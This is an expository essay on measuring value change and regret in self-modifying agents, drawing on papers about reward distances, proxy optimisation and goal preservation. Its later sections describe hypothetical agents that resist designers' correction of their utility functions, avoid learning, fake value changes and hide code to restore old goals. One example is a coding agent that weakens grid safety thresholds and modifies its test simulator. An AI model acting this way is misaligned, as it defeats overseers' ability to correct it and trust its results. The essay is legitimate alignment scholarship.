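# Regret and asymmetric measures of value change in self-modifying agents

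## What is a change of values, and what could it mean to measure one?

A self-modifying agent can change its own workings, including its goals, as well as act on the world. For example, a program with access to its own source code could rewrite the part that scores outcomes, and it would then pursue whatever the new part scores highly. We can ask how large such a change of goals is and whether the agent should accept it. Researchers have proposed several measures of its size. Regret is the utility lost when a successor with different values acts in the agent's place, and KL divergence compares the probabilities that two agents assign to their actions. Both generally give different numbers when the two agents are swapped.

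### Outcomes, utility functions and policies

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states of the world that the agent does not control, and outcomes, which are what the agent ultimately cares about. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The walker gives utility 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry but encumbered and 0 to getting wet, and puts the chance of rain at 0.6. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

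EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

Contemporary decision theorists mostly read these numbers as a record of preferences, which need not be selfish, and not as amounts of money or pleasure. Because the preferences cover gambles as well as certain outcomes, the spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order. Two people can rank the outcomes the same way and still make different choices about the umbrella. In a second version of the example, the utilities are 8, 4 and 2. The ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it.

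A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is optimal for a utility function if no other policy has higher expected utility. When an agent acts over many steps, researchers usually score each step with a reward function and have the agent maximise the total, often giving later rewards less weight.

### Self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple formal model. At each step, an ordinary agent chooses an action and the environment returns a percept. A self-modifying agent both acts in the world and chooses the policy, or the utility function, that it will have at the next step. To stay unchanged, it chooses its current one again. Changing the utility function affects behaviour indirectly, because later versions of the agent adapt to the new goal. The model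 overstates what real systems can do, since it lets the agent make practically any modification at any time.

Their main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. The interface has a bug that lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a certain string instead of a move. The agent before such a change is called the original agent, and the agent after it is called the successor.

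Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy takes the whole history of actions and percepts as input, so a program that plays differently after a thousand games may still be following the policy it started with.

### Values, beliefs and ability

Behaviour can change without any change in values. Everitt and colleagues define an agent's belief, which gives the probability of the next percept after any history, separately from its policy and utility function. If a new forecast lowers the chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.4, the earlier walker with utilities 10, 5 and 0 leaves the umbrella at home, because leaving it has expected utility 6 and taking it has 5. The shift to utilities 8, 4 and 2 produced the same switch with no change in the forecast. Someone who saw only that the walker had left the umbrella at home could not tell whether the forecast or the utilities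 had changed.

An agent's behaviour can also change because its abilities have changed. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. It will act differently afterwards, but we wouldn't attribute that to new goals. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes how this problem arises in machine learning. Engineers often check a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. If the policy behaves badly, the reward function may be wrong, or the training may have failed to optimise it.

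Observing more of an agent's behaviour cannot by itself show whether its values have changed. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least in a setting without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action agrees with the policy. We can therefore always redescribe a clumsy agent as a skilful agent with odd goals. To say that an agent's values have changed, we need some access to its utility function or an assumption about it.

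### Three options, three utility functions

A hypothetical agent can bring about any one of three outcomes, A, B or C. It starts with the utility function u0. It can become an agent with u1, which can then become an agent with u2.

| Utility function | A | B | C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | A, B, C |
| u1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | B, C, A |
| u2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | C, A, B |

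The 0.9 in the first row means that the original agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability 0.9 and C otherwise. The agent values B nearly as much as A, and C far less.

Given a free choice, the agent with u0 picks A, the agent with u1 picks B and the agent with u2 picks C. Each row shifts the numbers in the row above one place to the right, so the two changes have the same form. Yet in the change from u0 to u1, the two agents rank each other's choices very differently. The agent with u0 ranks B a close second, while the agent with u1 ranks A last.

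Here the change of values shows in what the agents choose, but values can also change without affecting present choices. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks A above B above C and a system that has learned to rank A above C above B. While A is available, the system does what the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the system chooses C, the user's least favoured option. In the table's numbers, this would be a change from (1, 0.9, 0) to (1, 0, 0.9). A measure based only on choices made while A is available would put the size of that change at zero.

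### Rescaling

Multiplying u0 by 10 and adding 5 gives (15, 14, 5) but leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The agent still ranks A over B over C and is still indifferent between B and the gamble on A, because 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14. More generally, if every utility u(o) becomes x · u(o) + y, with x positive, then every expected utility becomes x · EU + y, and the acts stay in the same order. (A negative x would reverse the preferences, and x = 0 would make the agent indifferent between all acts.) According to a theorem given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them, and it is unique only up to a transformation of this kind with x positive. A change of values is therefore a move from one utility function to another that no such transformation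 can produce.

So subtracting one function from the other is a bad way to measure a change of values. The gaps between u0 and u1 on the three options are 1, 0.1 and 0.9, which add up to 2. The gaps between u0 and its rescaled version are 14, 13.1 and 5, which add up to 32.1. This measure therefore puts u0 about sixteen times further from a function that represents the same preferences than from u1, which has a different favourite.

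We can remove this freedom with a convention that gives the best option 1 and the worst 0, as all three functions in the table do. Any two functions that represent the same preferences then have the same numbers. But the convention cannot establish that a unit of u0 matters as much as a unit of u1. Philosophers face the same problem when comparing utilities between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice's and Bob's utilities each depend on their own preferences, and no preferences span the two, so we can't assume that her 10 equals his 10.

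The same difficulty arises with a single agent. A LessWrong post, *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, considers whether an agent that is unsure which of two utility functions is its own should follow a probability-weighted mixture of them. The option that the mixture favours depends on how the functions are scaled. Adding u0 and u1 as they stand gives options A, B and C totals of 1, 1.9 and 0.9, so B wins. Multiplying u0 by 20 first doesn't change the preferences it represents, but the totals become 20, 19 and 0.9, so A wins.

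The chess agent's rewrite looks attractive only if you compare raw numbers across functions in this way. A function that returns 1 for everything differs only by a constant from one that returns 0 for everything, and both represent an agent with no preferences.

Comparisons within a single function are safer. For the original agent, the gap between A and B is one tenth of the gap between A and C, and rescaling does not change that fraction. A loss expressed as a share of one agent's range from worst to best is therefore meaningful, even when a difference between two agents' numbers is not.

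Reward functions that score single steps can be changed in another harmless way, called potential shaping. It assigns a number to each state and adds a bonus to each step that depends only on how that number changes. Over a long run the bonuses cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when positive scaling and potential shaping turn one into the other.

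### Distances and directed measures

An ordinary distance, like that between two points on a map, is zero from a thing to itself and positive between different things. It is symmetric, meaning that it is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Mathematicians call a function with these properties a metric. In the example, the triangle inequality would guarantee that the distance from u0 to u2 is at most the distance from u0 to u1 plus the distance from u1 to u2, so an agent that added up the sizes of its steps would have an upper bound on how far it had drifted from u0.

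A metric must put a positive distance between any two different functions, which is unwelcome when the functions represent values. For example, (1, 0.9, 0) and (15, 14, 5) describe the same preferences, but a metric must treat them as some distance apart. A pseudometric is also symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be zero between two different things. Gleave and colleagues conclude that a pseudometric is usually the best choice for comparing reward functions, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives the same reason, which is that functions may differ numerically and still have the same optimal policies.

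A directed measure is not symmetric. Walking times between mountain villages, for example, are longer uphill than downhill. They still obey the triangle inequality, because a walker can always go through a third village if that is faster. KL divergence is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality. Without symmetry, the distance between two agents depends on which one the measurement starts from. Without the triangle inequality, the sizes of two successive changes do not limit the distance from start to finish, so two small changes may together measure as a very large one.

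Those drawbacks are real, but symmetric measures have one too. A symmetric measure assigns one number to the pair u0 and u1, so it cannot show that one agent would find the other's choice nearly as good as its own, while the other would find the first agent's choice the worst available.

### Whose values judge the change?

Measuring a loss requires a utility function, and somebody has to choose which one. One option is u0, the utility function the agent had before the change. Judged by u0, becoming an agent with a new utility function u1 means getting a second choice instead of a first. Everitt and colleagues score performance by the agent's initial utility function, tacitly assuming that it captures what the designers wanted.

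The modification looks different when judged by u1, the values held after the change. The original agent was about to pick the worst of the three options by u1, and the modification prevented it. The chess agent's rewrite also passes this test, since its new function gives every position the maximum score, including lost ones.

The remaining candidate is a neutral standard that belongs to neither the original agent nor the successor. Expected utility theory does not supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside which values are appropriate. The philosopher John Broome comes closer. The Encyclopedia reports his view that utility measures objective betterness instead of anyone's preference, and that one thing is better than another if and only if a rational person would prefer it.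 The mathematics permits this reading as readily as the usual one, but it does not determine which of A, B and C a rational person would prefer. The table does not determine this either, because relabeling the options can turn any of the three functions into any other.

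## How much does an agent lose when a successor with other values acts in its place?

If the agent with u0 becomes an agent with u1, it brings about B instead of A. Regret is the size of that loss by a stated utility function. Write π0 for a policy that is best by u0, π1 for a policy that is best by u1, and EU0 and EU1 for expected utility by the two functions. Then:

Regret to the original agent = EU0(π0) − EU0(π1)

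Regret to the successor = EU1(π1) − EU1(π0)

Gleave and colleagues use the same difference for reward functions, with total discounted reward in place of expected utility. Neither difference can be negative, because no policy scores higher on an agent's own function than that agent's best policy.

In the three-option example, the original agent loses 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 as measured by u0 when the successor chooses, which is a tenth of the distance between its worst and best outcomes. If the original's choice were followed instead, the successor would lose 1 − 0 = 1 as measured by u1, which is the full distance between its own worst and best outcomes.

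The two regrets differ because they depend on different entries in the table. Regret to the original depends on the value u0 assigns to B, and regret to the successor depends on the value u1 assigns to A. Either entry can change while the other stays the same.

### Other meanings of regret

Regret in this sense is not the emotion. The successor prefers B, and nobody need feel or even notice the loss of 0.1.

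In learning theory, cumulative regret is how much less total reward a learner gets over many rounds than the best fixed choice would have given. The reward function stays the same and the shortfall comes from ignorance, so a good learner misses less and less per round. A successor with u1, by contrast, would keep choosing B however much it learned about the three options.

The statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret, a rule for choosing under uncertainty, also uses a single utility function. It measures how far each act falls short of the best act in each state of the world, then selects the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. The walker with utilities 8, 4 and 2 would fall short by 4 after taking the umbrella on a dry day and by 2 after leaving it on a wet one, so under this rule the walker should leave it.

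### How far apart the two regrets can be

If u0 is instead (1, 1 − e, 0), where e is a small positive number, and u1 is unchanged, the original still chooses A and the successor still chooses B. Regret to the original is e and regret to the successor is still 1, so the successor's regret is 1/e times the original's. This ratio is 10 for e = 0.1 and 1,000 for e = 0.001, and it grows without limit as e approaches 0.

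The ratio grows because the original agent's loss shrinks. With both utility functions scaled to run from 0 to 1, neither regret can exceed 1, and the successor stands to lose the same amount whether e is 0.001 or 0.1. The ratio compares a fraction of one agent's utility range with a fraction of the other's, so the earlier caution about comparing utilities between agents also applies here.

### Ties and indifference

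At e = 0 the original agent is indifferent between A and B, so it loses nothing when the successor picks B. The successor's regret, however, is 1 if the original would have picked A and 0 if the original would have picked B, and u0 does not determine which. The original's loss can be undetermined in the same way. A successor with utilities (0, 1, 1) is indifferent between B and C, and the original, with u0 as in the table, loses 0.1 if the successor picks B and 1 if it picks C.

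The definition therefore needs a rule for ties. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models people who train an agent whose values only approximate their own. It counts the agent's value function as catastrophic only if every way of optimising it to the limit ends badly for the people. This amounts to breaking ties in the people's favour, which would give a regret of 0.1 for the successor with (0, 1, 1). An original agent that wanted a guarantee would have to assume that ties break against it, which would give a regret of 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead puts all possible distributions over outcomes in an arbitrary fixed order and has the agent take the first of those it values most. This rule gives a single answer, though another order could give a different one.

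A successor with a constant utility function is indifferent between all options. If the function returns 1 for A, B and C, the successor's regret is 1 − 1 = 0 whichever option it gets. The chess agent's rewrite produces a successor of this kind. The original agent's regret could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which option the successor chooses. Low regret for the successor can therefore mean either that the two agents have similar preferences or that the successor has no preference among the options.

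*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a related result about pairs of reward functions that never strictly disagree, meaning that no switch of policy is better by one and worse by the other. Either the two functions rank all policies identically, or at least one of them is indifferent between all policies. An indifferent function gives every policy the same utility, so its utilities can't be scaled to run from 0 to 1, as is conventional. It seems best to report such functions separately, because a regret of zero doesn't reveal that they are indifferent.

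### What the loss is a loss from

The definition of regret compares the successor with the best the original agent could do. If the original would have done nothing, and inaction leads to C, then becoming an agent with u1 raises utility, as measured by u0, from 0 to 0.9. If the original's present policy instead picks among the three options at random, its expected utility is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63, and the change raises it by about 0.27. Regret is still 0.1 in both cases.

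The baseline should depend on the question. Comparing the best policy for each set of values holds skill fixed and isolates the difference in values. But an agent deciding whether to hand over to a successor needs to know what it would actually do if it kept control. An unskilled agent might serve its own values better by handing over to a capable successor whose values differ slightly.

Marklund and colleagues use two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's preferences. The primordial value is the best expected result from skilfully optimising a reward function that contains no such information. They consider cases where the primordial value is far lower, and define catastrophe as performance below a threshold between the two. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network will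 probably fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot that treats an untrained network's output as its reward might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

### The options on offer

Regret also depends on what the two agents can bring about. Removing one option at a time from the example, with u0 and u1 unchanged, gives these results:

| Available options | Original chooses | Successor chooses | Regret to the original | Regret to the successor |
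|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | 0.1 | 1 |
| A, B | A | B | 0.1 | 1 |
| A, C | A | C | 1 | 0.9 |
| B, C | B | B | 0 | 0 |

Without A, neither agent loses anything from the change of values. If B is removed instead, the original agent loses everything and becomes the one with slightly more to lose. Gleave and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero between any two reward functions.

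Regret therefore depends on the situation as well as on the two utility functions. An agent that calculated zero regret when only B and C were available would not know from that result how much it would lose if A later became available.

Considering only the best policies is a further restriction. Skalse and colleagues argue that Gleave and colleagues' measure of regret fails to capture what matters in practice. They prefer worst-case regret, which covers any switch to a policy that is no worse under the other function.

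### The power to optimise

Real agents optimise imperfectly, and we can ask how the loss changes as they improve. Cross and colleagues describe a kind of optimiser that makes this easy to calculate. It starts from prior probabilities p(x) and gives each outcome x a new probability proportional to p(x) · e^(k·u(x)), where k is its optimising power. At k = 0 the probabilities don't change, and as k grows they concentrate on the outcomes with the highest u(x).

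Starting from equal probabilities for A, B and C, the expected shortfalls from each judge's best outcome are:

| Optimising power k | Loss by u0 when the agent optimises u1 | Loss by u1 when the agent optimises u0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

At zero power the two losses are equal, and the asymmetry appears only as the agents get better at pursuing their goals. The loss by u1, in the right-hand column, rises steadily towards 1, because a more powerful agent with u0 more reliably brings about A, the outcome that u1 rates worst. The loss by u0 rises at first, as probability moves from A to both B and C, then falls towards 0.1 as the agent with u1 learns to separate B from C. More power makes the optimiser's favourite outcome more certain, but it doesn't always increase regret, because the loss depends on how the other function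 rates that outcome.

More power can also give an agent more options. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a utility company has a coding agent maintain the software for an energy grid, and rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated tests. An agent that acts at random would struggle even to get a change accepted. A very capable one might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and modify the simulator so that its code still passes. Both agents have a reward function that differs from the company's wishes, but only the capable one can reach the states where the difference matters.

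A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a true objective. According to Goodhart's law, optimising a proxy eventually stops helping the true objective and begins to harm it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, mixed them in varying proportions to make proxies closer to or further from the true function, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the pattern was common but far from universal, at least for random rewards in small worlds. The figure counts only these falls. In the other experiments, true reward may have levelled off below its best attainable value, which would still be regret.

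The loss depends on the path of optimisation as well as its endpoint. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with a few possible outputs, where expected true reward is about 0.31 before any optimisation. With a proxy that overrates rare, poor outputs, true reward rises to about 0.67, then falls to about 0.40 under stronger pressure. With a proxy that overrates an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start. Restricting the optimiser to a limited family of policies leaves true reward at 0.60 with the first proxy, but with the second it can still drop to about 0.04.

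Marklund and colleagues prove a modest result in favour of restraint, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any amount of information about the designer's preferences, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount will beat the contemporary value if the agent optimises it gently enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation pressure exist, but not that anyone can find them.

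### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person and a machine instead of an agent and its later self. The person corresponds to the original agent in the example, and uses one utility function to judge the results of a machine that optimises another.

In their model, the person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. The machine receives a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes and rises with each of them. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, which restricts the feasible combinations, and each attribute has a floor. The machine moves the world through feasible states and eventually raises the proxy to its highest feasible value, or without limit.

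Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process settles in a single state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one of them were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. They point out that this may not be harmful, since the floors may be tolerable.

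According to the second theorem, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough and the feasible states above any given utility form a compact set. Compactness here means, loosely, that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. It holds, for instance, if attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resource, and the extra utility per unit of resource approaches zero as an attribute grows. If compactness fails, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

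Their example is a recommender system that affects ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. For illustration, suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system moves resources towards these two, utility first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 if the system passes through the point where all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero.

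The person has lost 1.9 relative to the start and 5.9 relative to the best feasible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the first comparison, whereas regret uses the second. The omission does not make regret unequal for the two sides in this example either. The person loses 5.9 out of 20, or 29%, and the proxy would also fall by 29%, from 14.1 to 10, if the machine had to accept the person's favourite state.

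The losses in the theorem can be unlimited only if the utility function has no lower bound. If utility is scaled from 0 to 1, an agent can lose at most 1.

### Objections and extensions

In the NeurIPS (2020) reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, one reviewer objected that much of the result depends on the assumptions of strict increase. The reviewer paraphrased the second theorem as the near-tautology that going arbitrarily far must do arbitrary harm unless there is a way to go arbitrarily far without doing so. Another doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent human preferences at all. These objections do not invalidate the proofs, but they limit what anyone can infer from them about real systems.

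The two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose also drew criticism. In the first, the machine holds every omitted attribute constant, and they show that a suitable proxy then rises and falls exactly with the person's utility. A reviewer replied that a machine told to hold a tree's height constant would have to keep cutting the tree. The second is to update the proxy at intervals so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most, but the same reviewer noted that picking out those attributes seems to require the utility function that nobody could write down.

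*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful and suggests that the answer raises a problem for applying decision theory. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth found the model insightful but too narrow, because a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be simpler than the true function.

Cross and colleagues consider proxies that include all the attributes but trade them off at different rates than the people do. On the Pareto frontier, no attribute can rise without another falling. However little the people value a given state on the frontier, an agent optimizing some proxy of this kind will bring about a state they value no more highly. In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both is still highest when satisfaction is zero and the kitchen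 makes as many meals as it can. The people do get some protection, because the agent always moves toward the frontier and never wastes anything that either side values.

A single wrong value can cause a large loss. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four possible settings, which the people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. This choice loses 0.9 by the people's function, while the people's choice would lose only 0.1 by the agent's. The people, who are in the original agent's position here, bear most of the loss, the reverse of the three-option example.

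*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with an even smaller mistake. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at one state that is useful only as a step towards the goal, where the proxy reward is a twentieth of the reward at the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to an ordinary state for a very long time, so it gets a higher average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate state forever.

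These cases show that small differences in values can cause large regret, but not how often they do. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own theorems, and add that a probability would require some assumption about which proxies training tends to produce. Marklund and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of bits about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to optimise it safely. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the proxy must cover in case the agent can't attain the first few. For the coding agent, they suggest a bound of terabytes multiplied by millions or billions.

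That estimate depends on the assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most of them. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version of the result in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that the bound stays large if an agent that can't attain one outcome in a group usually can't attain the others either. It is still unclear how far this holds for real preferences.

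## Should the change be judged by the values held before it?

An agent deciding whether to become its successor can use only its present utility function, so it will measure the loss from the change as regret to the original agent. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses a machine that cares only about making paperclips and considers caring about thumbtacks instead. Since it has not switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and keeping the old goal will probably produce more.

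In the three-option example, the agent with u0 expects a utility of 1 from staying as it is, 0.9 from becoming an agent with u1, and 0 from becoming an agent with u2. It would give up as much as a tenth of its utility range to avoid the first change and the whole range to avoid the second.

This argument is a prediction of what the agent will do. Whether anyone else should want the agent to do it depends on how good its present values are.

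### Goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential informal version of the argument in 2008. As Everitt and colleagues summarise it, any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue it. According to Miller and colleagues, Omohundro allowed exceptions when the agent has preferences about the form of its own utility function, when storing the function takes substantial resources, or when changing it improves how other agents behave.

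Jürgen Schmidhuber, another computer scientist, built the same standard into a design called the Gödel machine. The machine can rewrite any part of its source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine can rewrite even its utility function only if it first proves that the rewrite is useful according to the present utility function. The proof must show a strict gain, so the machine never makes a change that is only as good as making no change.

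Hibbard proves a similar result, his Proposition 4, for an agent whose policy π returns two things after each history h: an action a′ and the policy π′ to use from then on. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the last term averages over the observations that may follow a′. The agent always selects the action and policy with the highest value. According to the proposition, it will always select its present policy again.

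The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were strictly better after some history, it would also be strictly better after at least one possible next observation, where it would have to select a better combination of action and policy than the present policy does. But the present policy, by definition, selects the best combination after every history.

Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. The proposition depends largely on the last assumption. Everitt and colleagues point out that it also holds for an agent that does not realise that self-modification will affect its behaviour. Such an agent sees no gain in changing its policy, so under the last assumption it keeps the one it has.

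Hibbard argues that the proposition doesn't stop an agent from improving its beliefs. He says an agent can't assess a better predictive model by looking forward with its existing one, but can learn it from its history, which his framework already allows. The agent has no such record for checking its utility function unless its designers supply one.

### A model in which actions select the next utility function

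In the self-modification model, the agent selects its next utility function along with each action in the world, and the percept that follows depends only on the action. To evaluate such a pair, the agent needs to predict who will be choosing afterwards, and Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of doing this:

- Ignorant value = expected utility now + γ × the value of continuing with the present policy
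- Realistic value = expected utility now + γ × the value of continuing with the policy just selected

Both use the present utility function throughout. (A third kind of agent, which they call hedonistic, scores the future by its future utility functions and so favours the chess agent's rewrite.)

Suppose that the agent with u0 selects a utility function at the first step, and that its successor picks A, B or C at the second. Without discounting, the two estimates are:

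| Utility function selected | Successor picks | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | A | 1 | 1 |
| u1 | B | 1 | 0.9 |
| u2 | C | 1 | 0 |

The ignorant agent expects to pick A however it modifies itself. The realistic agent foresees its successor's choice, and subtracting each of its estimates from 1 gives the regret to the original agent.

Theorem 15 generalises the ignorant column. If two policies differ only in the successor they select after one history, and neither the policies nor the utility function depends on the record of past modifications, then both policies have the same ignorant value. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself or not at any step, and it could install u2 as readily as it keeps u0. The main danger is that it damages itself by accident, like the Mars rover that runs into a rock. The word "ignorant" is slightly misleading, because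 an agent could fully understand self-modification and still choose by this value function.

Theorem 16 concerns the realistic agent. Write Q0 for realistic value by the original utility function, π0 for the original policy and πt for the policy in use t steps later. If π0 is optimal by Q0, then

Q0(h, πt(h)) = Q0(h, π0(h))

for every history h that the agent's own choices lead to, whatever percepts arrive. In other words, every later policy acts as well by u0 as the original would have done.

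The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the policy at some step still acts optimally as measured by u0. If it selected a next policy that acted suboptimally after some percept, its expected utility, measured by u0, would fall, because the agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability. An optimal policy therefore never selects such a successor, so the next policy also acts optimally.

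The restriction to the agent's own path permits some strange successors. Suppose A is always available unless the agent destroys it. The agent with u0 could then accept the utilities (1, 0, 0.9), since a successor with those values would also leave A intact and pick it. The successor would choose C over B if A were gone, but neither agent would destroy A. If A could disappear by chance, the original agent would refuse the change, because the successor might then choose C instead of B.

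### What is tautological in the result

Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". They measure performance by expected utility under the initial utility function, including the effects of self-modification. The realistic value function is a recursive way of writing the same quantity, so an agent that maximises it will perform well by this measure.

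It is less obvious that the successors will also behave well, because the original policy selects only the first action. Later policies select all the others and can break ties in any way. Theorem 16 covers all these successors and holds for every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard's proposition establishes only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. Such a penalty would be hard to write because it would have to allow useful changes such as faster code.

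The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions modify it and what will follow, and that it chooses optimally. It also protects only the utility function. A realistic chess agent would refuse to install a utility function that always returns 1, because its successor would then play worse. But its reward arrives as part of the percept, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

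### Changes that present values favour

Miller and colleagues argue that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to score better under its present one. They say this can happen when the better behaviour includes changing the function, as when a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it comes to value something else. Otherwise, the agent could adopt the better behaviour and keep its function.

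In the three-option example, suppose a gatekeeper inspects the agent's utility function, lets an agent with u1 choose freely and forces C on an agent with u0. u0 then assigns 0 to keeping u0 and 0.9 to changing to u1, so the agent's present values favour the change. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts don't depend on self-modifications.

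An agent will usually have a reason to change its utility function only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe that function. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it would probably keep its values, but Miller and colleagues expect agents of nearly equal power to have many reasons to change theirs. For example, two agents might have to divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. If one visibly acquires an enormous aversion to receiving less than $80, the other will probably concede. If both acquire this aversion, they will get nothing.

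In another of their cases, the successor's suffering serves the original agent's values. A paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it visibly changes its utility function to make green paperclips extremely painful to it. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and the original utility function counts these like any other paperclips.

An agent would do better still by only appearing to change, so other agents will look for evidence that is hard to fake. The agent might also hide a program that later restores its old utility function. Its successor doesn't want the old function back, so it would have reason to search for the program.

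An agent can approve every change to its values and still end up working against its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each agreeing to value both goods equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their mixed values, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so both agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that was worse by its original values. But an ally would have less reason to trust an agent whose old goals could still override the shared ones.

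### Correction and learning

As Everitt and colleagues concede, an agent that protects its values will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrongly specified initial utility function. Suppose they installed u0 by mistake. Measured by u0, the correction lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 if they had meant to install u1, and by 1 if they had meant u2. The designers are worse off the further the agent's present choices fall short of what they wanted, but the agent's resistance depends only on how much utility it would lose as measured by u0.

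The same standard can stop an agent from learning about values. Suppose the designers think u0 and u1 are equally likely to be right. They build an agent that starts with the average of the two, (0.5, 0.95, 0.45), and switches to the right one when evidence arrives. Judged by the average, refusing to learn is worth 0.95, because the agent will pick B. Learning leads to A half the time and B the other half, so it is worth (0.5 + 0.95)/2, or about 0.73. A realistic agent would therefore turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Everitt and colleagues expect this wherever learning works by replacing the initial utility function. They add that realistic agents may stop exploring their environment, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

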